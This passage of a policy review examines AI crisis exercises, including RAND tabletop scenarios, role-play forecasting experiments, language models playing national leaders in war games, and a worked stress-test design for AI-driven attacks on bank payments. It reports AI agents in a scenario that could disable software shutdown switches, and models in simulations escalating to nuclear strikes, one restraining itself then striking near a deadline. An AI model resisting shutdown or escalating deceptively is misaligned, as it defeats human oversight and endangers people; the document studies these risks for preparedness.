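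Every group tried to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. Players then realised they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could organise a shutdown at all. Private companies own most of the machines, and many robots come from abroad. Some players proposed building physical shutdown switches into each machine, since an agent that controls a machine's software might disable a software switch. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. The security concern is serious because anyone who gained control of a national shutdown system could use it to stop the country's vehicles.

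In the second turn, all four groups wanted to coordinate a response with companies and foreign governments. Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to do this. If one group in four would notice such a problem, the chance that nobody notices it is 75 per cent in a single run and 32 per cent across four runs. RAND therefore has a good reason to keep sessions short and repeat them, even though a longer session would allow more careful discussion.

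All the groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to set up a back channel to China before any such crisis. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others expected this to wreck equipment the response would need.

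Finally, the players wanted a psychological analysis of the agents, to work out their goals and how to communicate with them. The request was reasonable, but nobody in the room could meet it, and the organisers had given the agents no known motive for players to discover.

### Viral Uplift: a pandemic followed by an arms race

In the second scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the accidental release of a virus that someone has generated with AI causes a global pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons, so players have to deal with an arms race as well as a public health emergency. Ten groups played the scenario, with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

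Other organisers have built their scenarios around a deliberate act. In February 2025, NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. An accident makes some decisions harder, because threats of retaliation cannot deter it and whoever is responsible has a reason to hide information that other countries need.

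RAND's players debated whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The second question depends largely on the first. If AI mainly speeds up people who already have the expertise, a government can concentrate on watching a fairly small number of them. If it gives the ability to many people who lacked it, there will be too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. But restrictions might also slow researchers who use the same models to develop medicines, and players discussed this tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. They also had to consider when another country's pursuit of biological weapons would justify retaliation.

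Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. A main advantage of surveillance is that it works wherever a disease comes from. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means finding it at a sixteenth of the size, for example at 50 cases instead of 800. Fifty is about the number of patients in Exercise Alice, the British coronavirus exercise of 2016, and is few enough to make isolation and contact tracing practical.

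The ranking also depends on where the scenario starts. The virus has already escaped when the players enter, so measures that might have prevented its creation can no longer help. Players might have ranked controls on AI models higher if the scenario had started a few months earlier, with a developer deciding which safeguards to build in. Surveillance would also do little to stop the arms race in the second part. Players wanted to address that with better monitoring of who was acquiring the weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

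An exercise about a natural virus might well have produced the same first choice, so the ranking is weak evidence about the danger from AI. NTI concluded from its own exercise that the misuse of AI in biology was a plausible near-term risk. The exercise is not evidence for this, because the organisers wrote the misuse into the scenario, though specialists may have good reasons to believe it.

### FlowGPT: a national champion and its open-weight rival

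RAND Europe worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to use the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each country had one session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

In the first turn, criminals are using a frontier AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyber attacks. The government has funded the model's developer and publicly supported it. The government could therefore press the company to restrict access, but doing so would mean admitting that it had failed to control a product it had promoted, and harming a company it regards as a strategic asset.

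In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The government loses the leverage it had in the first turn, because even if it persuaded FlowGPT's developer to withdraw the model completely, the criminals could download the competitor's.

The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an operational problem that agencies could handle as usual. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on thresholds for declaring a crisis. A rise in cyber attacks is hard to classify because there may be no single event that obviously calls for a cabinet meeting. If attacks double every four days and ministers argue for eight days, they will face four times as many attacks when they start to act. Ministers who promoted FlowGPT also have a motive to call the problem routine, and a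 threshold agreed beforehand would leave them less room to do so.

However, a threshold based on the number of AI-enabled attacks would be hard to apply, because victims often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. Counting the harm would be more practical. For example, the cabinet might have to meet whenever cyber attacks stop essential services at three organisations within a week, or stop a payment system for a day. The rule should require a meeting but not dictate the response, because three unrelated failures might occasionally trigger it.

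The officials also wanted governments to be able to evaluate models independently. In the exercise, they had to rely on the developer's account of FlowGPT's risks. The developer could decide what to disclose, and it might have lost customers and public money by reporting alarming risks. Without other evidence, the officials could not judge how strict their response needed to be.

Independent evaluation would remain useful in the second turn, when most of the government's other tools would not. Conditions on public funding, for example, affect only companies that want the money. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government with the right staff could test it without the developer's permission and find out which kinds of attack it made easier. Although the government could not recall the model, it could tell hospitals and banks what to defend first. The officials thought specific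 advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence. They could have given little such advice in the exercise, because their agencies had never assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks.

The officials' conclusion that governments needed to evaluate models warrants some caution because the exercise was created with help from the AI Security Institute, whose job is to evaluate models. The officials' difficulty seems real, but the finding would be more convincing if organisers with no stake in the result could reproduce it.

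The scenario probably also understates the value of leverage over a national developer. It introduces an equally capable open-weight model in the middle of the crisis, whereas the Bank of England's evidence suggested that open-weight models lag closed ones by several months. If that lag persists, restricting a closed model would give organisations time to fix their systems before criminals had an equally capable one. The extra time would also help officials cooperate with other countries, since they found that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. They had not decided whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

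### The case for games when there are no data

Nobody has observed AGI, and specialists disagree about what would count as it. Smith and colleagues argue that its effects could be so large, and their form is so uncertain, that the US government will probably develop laws and policies mainly in response to crises and particular incidents rather than in advance. A government can still prepare for incidents by building capabilities and writing plans, and games are a way to find out which ones it might need. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Researchers can run a game without a model of the problem, then use the players' arguments about what matters and why to work out how the parts of the problem may fit together.

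For RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters estimated the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Unlike the players' discussion in Robot Insurgency, these forecasts can be checked against what happened once that date has passed. But they would not help a minister decide what to do during an attack, which is what the players discussed.

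Governments need some idea of how likely a crisis is as well as a list of useful measures. A back channel to China costs little, so it may be worth having even if the chance of needing it is 1 per cent. The players of Robot Insurgency also wanted backup systems for finance, food supplies and health care across the United States. These could cost a great deal, and whether they are worth it depends partly on the probability of the crisis, which RAND's exercises were not designed to estimate.

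Lawson objects mainly that people come to treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. A 1996 RAND study described hypothetical Iranian cyber attacks that devastated the United States and its allies. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson wrote in October 2026 that cyber attacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. RAND could fairly reply that the study was not a prediction. But officials have limited time and money, and a vivid scenario may lead them to spend less of both on a duller but more likely one.

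Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile but is more suspicious of exercises by companies with something to gain. Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through how the public and politicians might revolt after a catastrophe caused by AI. Much of the planning was about how to educate members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence the laws that might follow. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, but many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

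A game's premise can reappear as its finding even when the organisers have nothing to sell. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 of RAND's games about economic disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm the safety net. The paper's main conclusion is that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has". But the games began with advanced AI causing profound economic disruption, so players were bound to find existing tools under strain. They can still suggest which tools would fail first and what might replace them.

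### How much weight the findings can bear

Robot Insurgency had four runs and the European exercise three. Smith and colleagues often report that something came up in all the runs, but with so few runs this can happen by chance. A topic that half of all possible groups would raise has a one in 16 chance of coming up in all four runs. If analysts tracked 32 such topics, they could expect two to appear in every run. With ten runs, as in Viral Uplift, the chance for each topic falls to about one in 1,000.

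More runs would not correct a bias in who takes part. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only 17 were current or former US officials. Eleven of the officials were in the same run. Another run had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one official. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it, or were recommended by its own experts, so the players may have taken the danger more seriously than most officials would. They also knew the exercise was about AGI, which was a strong hint that AI was behind the unexplained cyber attack.

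The choice of players matters because their existing beliefs strongly affect what they recommend. In another scenario from the series, China launches a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within a year, and a US company then announces that it has already achieved it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to achieve AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about the safety of humanity were more willing to give up some of the US lead and seek an understanding with China. With different players, RAND might have reported a different majority view, although they would probably still have disagreed.

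The format also affects the findings. Facilitators ask players to diagnose the crisis and, unsurprisingly, players in all these scenarios wanted better ways to do so. Players also request capabilities without a budget. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks from Robot Insurgency, and a fixed imaginary budget would have forced players to choose between them. In a two-hour game with a dozen players, each has less than ten minutes to speak on average, because briefings take up some of the time.

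RAND analysts also observed the sessions and then interpreted the notes. Two RAND colleagues peer-reviewed the report on Robot Insurgency, but Smith and colleagues do not describe a second, independent reading of the session notes. Donors who also fund work on the dangers of AI, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, partly funded Robot Insurgency. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

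Players are most credible when they describe gaps in institutions they know. Senior European officials who say their agencies have no baseline assessment of exposure to AI-enabled attacks are in a good position to know, and their governments can check. The same is true of a former US official who says no plan exists for shutting down robots. Players' ideas about what an uncontrolled AI agent would do next deserve much less weight, because no player has experienced a crisis like the one in the scenario.

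RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as a rapid way to attribute the attack. This would improve the exercise by allowing a comparison. The case for investing in attribution becomes stronger if groups that know the attacker from the start agree on a response much sooner than groups that don't, but if they still argue for two hours, something else is delaying them.

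### Intelligence Rising: years of AI development in one game

A Day After exercise begins once the crisis has started, so players cannot influence the decisions that led to it. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible futures of AI, lets them make those decisions. Players pursue strategies for developing and governing AI over simulated years and face the results of their earlier choices, which makes the exercise a war game in the full sense.

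In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They report that races to develop AI tended to make the simulated world less stable, and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Players had trouble reconciling companies' interests with those of countries. AI's abilities could also change quickly enough to transform the situation.

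These patterns concern how a crisis develops, which a two-hour exercise with a fixed second turn can't examine. They also rest on more games than the findings from any of the three RAND scenarios. But they come partly from the facilitators' experience of the games, and people tend to remember dramatic games better than dull ones. How the games are adjudicated matters even more. If the rules give a decisive advantage to whoever develops the most powerful AI first, players have a strong reason to race, and the result may reflect the designers' assumption as much as the players' own inclinations.

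That assumption divided RAND's players in Two Moonshots, so it would be worth testing. Facilitators could run some games in which the first to succeed wins nearly everything and others in which the runner-up loses little. If players raced just as hard in both, it would be much harder to attribute the racing to the rules.

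## Experiments on whether role play predicts decisions and whether AI can play the roles

RAND's organisers say they aim for preparedness, not prediction, but preparedness also depends on players behaving roughly as real decision-makers would. If they don't, the exercise may expose the wrong gaps in a plan. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested this under controlled conditions by asking people to predict decisions in real conflicts that had already ended. Other researchers have since used language models as players.

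### Students, game theorists and eight real conflicts

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three forecasting methods on six conflicts, including a nurses' strike and a dispute over American footballers' pay. Participants chose the most likely decision from a short list. The first group, mostly students, read a description of the conflict and used their own judgement. The second group was 21 game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic decisions. The third group, 933 people who were also mostly students, acted out the conflicts. Each person read one role and negotiated with those playing the other roles, often for less than an hour. The decision they reached together counted as their forecast.

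On average across the conflicts, role play was right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and unaided judgement 28 per cent. Choosing at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

Critics suggested that game theorists might do better at forecasting other kinds of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. Green also dropped a case about a drug company because the other side, its customers, never took part. The table shows the combined results.

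| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American footballers' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
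| Iraq and Syria close to war over water, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The experiments depended on participants not knowing how the conflicts ended, so Green chose cases that few people were likely to recognise, disguised most of them, and asked participants whether they knew the real story. In the first study, Green excluded one game theorist who did. A role player recognised the steel company but could not remember its decision and did not mention it to her group. Nobody recognised the three newer cases.

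Acting out the conflict seems to matter more than the extra information in the role descriptions. Green cites an earlier experiment in which giving role descriptions to people who only read about a conflict did not make their forecasts more accurate. In the drug company case, role players had no opponent and were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for game theorists. This is only one case, but it suggests the results support war games between opposing teams more than tabletops in which one side discusses a scripted crisis, such as RAND's Day After sessions.

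A single role play was still wrong almost four times in ten, but the most common result across several groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. Repeating the role play is also affordable, as Green estimates that writing the description and running ten role plays costs about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time.

Green surveyed 77 people with an interest in conflicts, and they did not expect these results. Their median guess was that game theorists would be right half the time and role players 40 per cent. Managers may therefore dismiss a good forecast. Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once role-played how rival generators would behave in a new market, then ignored the result because it contradicted their own beliefs. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold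 the future". This is one manager's recollection, and people remember ignored warnings better when they come true.

### How far Green's results extend

Role play predicted decisions more accurately than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the two methods were equally good. But Green acknowledges that eight is a small sample and that nobody can show the conflicts are typical. Green also found no comparable research by anyone except J. Scott Armstrong, who had collected much of the data for four of the original six cases.

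For most of the conflicts, Green listed the possible decisions after the real one had been made, so he could include the right answer. Crisis planners don't have that hindsight, and few would have listed anything like the Hugging Face intrusion before July 2026. Even Green's lists were imperfect. He asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and in three conflicts most of them thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Role play still scored higher for usefulness, averaging 6.6 out of ten against 4.3 for the game theorists.

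The comparison with game theorists may also make role play look better than it is. The game theorists were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each case in the first study, and apparently built no formal models. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested experts who compared each conflict with similar past ones in a structured way. These experts were right 45 per cent of the time, a harder standard for role play to beat than the game theorists' 31 per cent.

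All of Green's conflicts had a few parties who had to settle on one decision. Some parts of a bank or hospital crisis are like this, such as two banks negotiating over when to reconnect, but other parts are not. Exercise Alice's players could not have used role play to learn how quickly a coronavirus would spread, and role play would be a poor way to predict what millions of depositors will do.

### Language models as national leaders

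Human players are expensive and hard to assemble, so organisers have long been tempted to replace them. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the US military first tried computer models in place of human players, play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons. Language models can at least read the same briefing as a person and explain their choices.

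In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary countries interact for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight countries in each game, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyber attack, and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in total. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, sometimes even when the game began peacefully.

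No humans played this game, so it does not show that people would have escalated less. The escalation score also gives great weight to rare events, because a nuclear strike adds 60 points and a peace negotiation subtracts only two.

The results also depend on how researchers set up the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, running ten games for each setting. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

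Elbaum and Panter take this as reassurance that users can control the models. It is less reassuring as a guide to how a real government would behave, because there is no reason to think either the original wording or the new one makes the models act as people would. The scoring also ignored whether countries achieved their aims, so a country could have earned a low score by giving in.

### The same crisis for experts and models

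Lamparth and colleagues directly compared human teams with language models in the same war game. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams, which advised the US president on a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they had to respond after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the game 80 times for each version of the instructions.

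The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams, and both responded differently to an aggressive China and a cautious one. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use the AI weapon for targeting, so neither was simply more aggressive or more cautious than the experts.

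Simulated and human players differed more in their discussions than in their decisions. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, and this "farcical harmony" persisted even when the researchers told them to argue. This may be partly because one model wrote every player's lines. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the team chose. Human players' recommendations depend heavily on their existing beliefs, as in RAND's Two Moonshots game, so this is a serious defect in a substitute for them.

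These models are now old. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce better discussions, but they were less confident that improvements would fix the unpredictable differences in strategy.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

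At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation that an accident raised to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

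GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back, but won six of the eight that had a time limit. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before the end. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. But there were few games, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Running each storyline with and without a deadline would be an inexpensive way to do so. The results would be relevant to designers of bank exercises, because payments also have deadlines.

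Payne compares the models with history, not with people playing the same game. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the models used them readily, perhaps because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But human players would also know that nobody will die. Payne's rules rewarded territorial gains, and in some scenarios the leader was told that "this opportunity may not come again", so people might have refused to concede too. Without a human group playing under the same rules, it is hard to say how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the game.

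### A thousand runs of the wrong player

AI players let researchers change one detail and run the game again, which is nearly impossible with ministers. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation for emergency planners in which agents with different personalities receive news and decide whether to pass it on or evacuate. Each message reaches a random 70 per cent of the agents, and in one version the messages include a warning about misinformation. A planner who doubts the 70 per cent figure can quickly rerun the simulation with 30 or 90. AI players also leave a full record. Payne's AI players produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, although a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice.

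More runs reduce random error but don't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently from people. Suppose 60 per cent of real bank managers would disconnect from a supplier after a suspected attack, but an AI player does so 80 per cent of the time. Ten runs would give an estimate of 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way, which is wide enough to include the true figure. A thousand runs would shrink the margin to 2.5 points, making the estimate look more reliable although it would still be 20 points too high.

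*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared models with people in repeated games where each player gains by being selfish but the group gains from cooperation. The models matched the overall level of cooperation over time but not the behaviour of individuals. That might be good enough to estimate how many banks will disconnect, but not to work out which bank will disconnect first or what would persuade it to wait, which is the information a regulator could act on.

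Lack of variety is a related weakness, as it was for AI traders. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines how researchers check such simulations, cites a study that compared models with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups. According to that study's title, models can "misportray and flatten" the groups they imitate. A simulated crisis meeting may therefore lack an unusual participant who would notice what the others miss.

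For now, AI players are most useful for testing an exercise before people play it. A designer could run a scenario 500 times with AI players to find out whether one option always wins or whether a small change in an inject reverses the result. If a small change does reverse the result, the designer knows to vary that detail between the human groups.

### What a validation study would need

Researchers can check an exercise against reality only if its organisers write down what they expect. The British pandemic exercises recorded problems but no probabilities, which is partly why people still argue about what was foreseen. A validation study would start with incidents whose outcome is still unknown, as Green recommended for future research. Before each incident ended, the researchers would fix the list of possible outcomes, including "something else", and record every forecast.

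Unresolved incidents are especially important for testing AI because a language model may have read detailed accounts of a past crisis. Disguising old conflicts worked with students, but a model may recognise a crisis even when the names are changed. Many cyber incidents end before anyone could organise a role play with human players, but ransom negotiations, strikes and disputes over when to reconnect a supplier often last long enough.

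The study would also need to compare role play with another method. The obvious choice is the judgement of experienced staff, which most organisations would otherwise rely on. A tougher comparison would be with experts who systematically compare the case with past incidents. If role play were right 60 per cent of the time and the staff 30 per cent, researchers would need about 40 incidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the true figures were 45 and 35 per cent, they would need about 375. No sector has that many major crises, so researchers would have to include ordinary outages and disputes and accept some doubt about whether the results apply to disasters.

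*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) recreates human experiments whose findings are supported by follow-up evidence, and checks one finding at a time whether simulated participants show the same effect. Exercise designers could do the same with findings such as banks' reluctance to prioritise payments, which would reveal differences that a single realism score would hide. If AI players reproduced that reluctance but not the difficulty of reconnecting, a designer would know that the reconnection part of the exercise still needed people.

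Exercises meant to train staff need a different test, because they can succeed without predicting anything. Organisers often rely on participants' opinions, as they did after Exercise Alice and Quantum Dawn VIII, but opinions do not show whether anyone would perform better in a crisis. A health service could find out by randomly choosing half of its hospitals to do an exercise this year and having the rest wait until next year. A few months after the exercise, it could send actors with fake symptoms to all the hospitals, unannounced, and record how long each one takes to isolate the actor.

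## How a stress test for frontier AI could be designed

Role play can suggest how banks would negotiate over when to reconnect, but it can't estimate how many banks an AI-driven attack would hit. A stress test for frontier AI needs a calculation of that number, then an exercise in which people decide how to respond, and finally checks on real systems to verify the figures. Suppose regulators want to build such a test for an invented payments system of ten banks, each the size of the one whose payments failed on payday.

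### Choosing a service and a limit

The regulators first choose one service, such as paying wages, because nobody can set a tolerance for a bank's computers in general. The payday bank had an impact tolerance of three days, which it exceeded if its systems were down for more than about 14 hours.

The system as a whole needs its own limit. Each bank normally handles 2 million payments a day and has room for another half a million. Eight healthy banks can therefore take on an extra 4 million a day, which is what two failed banks would normally handle. If a third bank fails, the other seven can take on only 3.5 million of the 6 million payments that need a new bank. The regulators therefore decide that the system fails the test if more than two banks are down for over 14 hours. This assumes that payments can move between banks at short notice, which is worth checking later.

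### From AI evaluations to scenario figures

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that an AI model's test scores are only inputs to a risk model. A score shows what an attacker might be able to do, but not how many wages would arrive late. To estimate that, the regulators also need to know how soon attackers can use a flaw after it becomes public, how many banks they can attack at once, how long banks take to patch the flaw, and how long they take to recover.

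Without AI, attackers might need a day to notice a newly published flaw, eight to write a program that exploits it and three to find banks that run the software, or 12 days in all. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives evidence on how much of this work AI can do. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend implied.

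By December, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest test network, solving it in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so criminals using the public versions might do worse.

This evidence suggests that writing the exploit could take hours instead of eight days, which would cut the total from 12 days to about four and a half. If AI agents also watch for new flaws and search for banks that have them, the total might fall to two days. However, none of the evidence measures how many days a criminal gang would need.

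The regulators also have to decide which models the criminals have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in July 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag seems to have held since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model published in November with a closed one from June. But the lag may depend on the skill. An earlier version of Kimi was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For a severe scenario set in the summer of 2027, the regulators could reasonably assume that criminals can do what the best closed models did in December 2026.

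Money is unlikely to limit the number of banks attackers target. The BIS paper on machine attacks estimates that an attack using one of the cheaper models can cost as little as $50 to $100. At that price, attacking ten banks instead of one adds less than $1,000. Even if only one attempt in 100 works, each success costs $10,000 at most. Cheaper models may be less capable, though. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but AISI found that DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July Bailey thought the cost of the most advanced models might restrain attackers with less money, but that cost matters less if a cheaper model can do enough damage.

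The other two figures have to come from the banks. Patching is slow partly because regulators want it to be careful. ESRB (2026), a paper from the EU body that monitors financial system risks, notes that the required testing and validation keep systems stable but may delay defences against fast-moving threats. The regulators should ask each bank for the dates of its last 20 urgent patches, since its written policy may state only how long patching should take. For recovery, the best evidence is a timed attempt to restore the system.

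### Ten separate risks or one shared risk

The number of banks that fail together depends heavily on what they share. Suppose a wave of attacks gives each of the ten banks a 5 per cent chance of a long outage. If the outages are independent, there is a 59.87 per cent chance that no bank fails, 31.51 per cent that exactly one does and 7.46 per cent that exactly two do, which leaves about a 1.2 per cent chance that three or more fail.

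Now suppose one shared component, such as a piece of security software, causes every outage. Either all ten banks fail or none does, so the chance that three or more fail together is 5 per cent. This is more than four times as high as before, although each bank's own risk hasn't changed. Ten separate stress tests would give the same results in both cases.

Experience can also be misleading. If the risks are independent, a wave of attacks has a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one outage, so the industry sees the problem regularly. With the shared component, 95 per cent of waves cause no outages, so the component can seem very reliable even though the other 5 per cent stop every bank.

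Most real systems are somewhere in between. If the shared component alone has a 2 per cent chance of failing and other causes make up the rest of each bank's 5 per cent, the chance of three or more failures is about 2.3 per cent, still twice the independent figure. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook such dependencies.

To find shared components, the regulators need every bank to list the software and suppliers behind its payments, including its suppliers' suppliers. No bank can compare the lists itself, because each sees only its own. Suppose the comparison shows that six of the ten banks use the same component.

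### Setting severity without a history of losses

Lenders have decades of data on mortgage defaults, although the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still made the mistake of not keeping its loss model up to date. There is no comparable record of AI-driven attacks on banks, so regulators need another basis for deciding how severe the scenario should be.

A reverse stress test is a good place to start because it needs no probabilities. Suppose the six banks that share the component would take three, four, five, seven, ten and 14 days to patch it. When the attackers are ready, they hit every bank that has not finished patching. Each bank they hit needs ten hours to recover with help from the supplier's engineers, who can work with only two banks at a time. If all six are hit, the first two are back after ten hours, the next two after 20 and the last two after 30.

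| Time attackers need | Banks hit | Banks down for more than 14 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 1 | 0 | Pass |
| 6 days | 3 | 1 | Pass |
| 4 days | 4 | 2 | Pass |
| 3 days | 5 | 3 | Fail |
| 2 days | 6 | 4 | Fail |

The system fails if the attackers need less than four days. The calculation is pessimistic, because some attacks on unpatched banks would not work, but it is also useful for comparing remedies. Even if attackers need only two days, the system passes if every bank halves its patching time, or if the supplier has enough engineers to help four banks at once. The regulators can compare the cost of these remedies before anyone agrees on how likely the attack is.

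The four-day figure also makes the experts' task easier, because they only have to forecast whether attackers could be ready within four days, rather than the course of AI. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured estimates, with a check on how accurate the experts are. Typically, each expert answers alone and gives a range as well as a best guess. The organisers also include some questions whose answers they already know. If an expert's ranges should contain the truth nine times in ten but do so only five times, the organisers can give that expert's views less weight.

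Suppose five experts' best guesses are one, two, two, four and ten days. Three expect a clear failure and two expect a pass, but the average, 3.8 days, suggests a narrow failure. The regulators should therefore report the disagreement and ask which part of the attack it concerns. Experts can also have common-cause failures. If all five rely on the same AISI evaluations, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

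Insurers can also estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened without having to say how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario that the US government's terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers. A car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and the scenario specifies the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. The insurers estimate how much they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

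The detail makes the answers comparable, because every insurer estimates its losses from the same explosion. A payments scenario could specify the component, the hour of the attack and the records the attackers alter. But a bank may prepare for that component and neglect the others, so regulators should change the details each time.

### Alternating stories and estimates

Carpenter and colleagues propose making this a regular process for frontier AI, which they call dark speculation. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. The aim is to imagine disasters in the last group before they happen.

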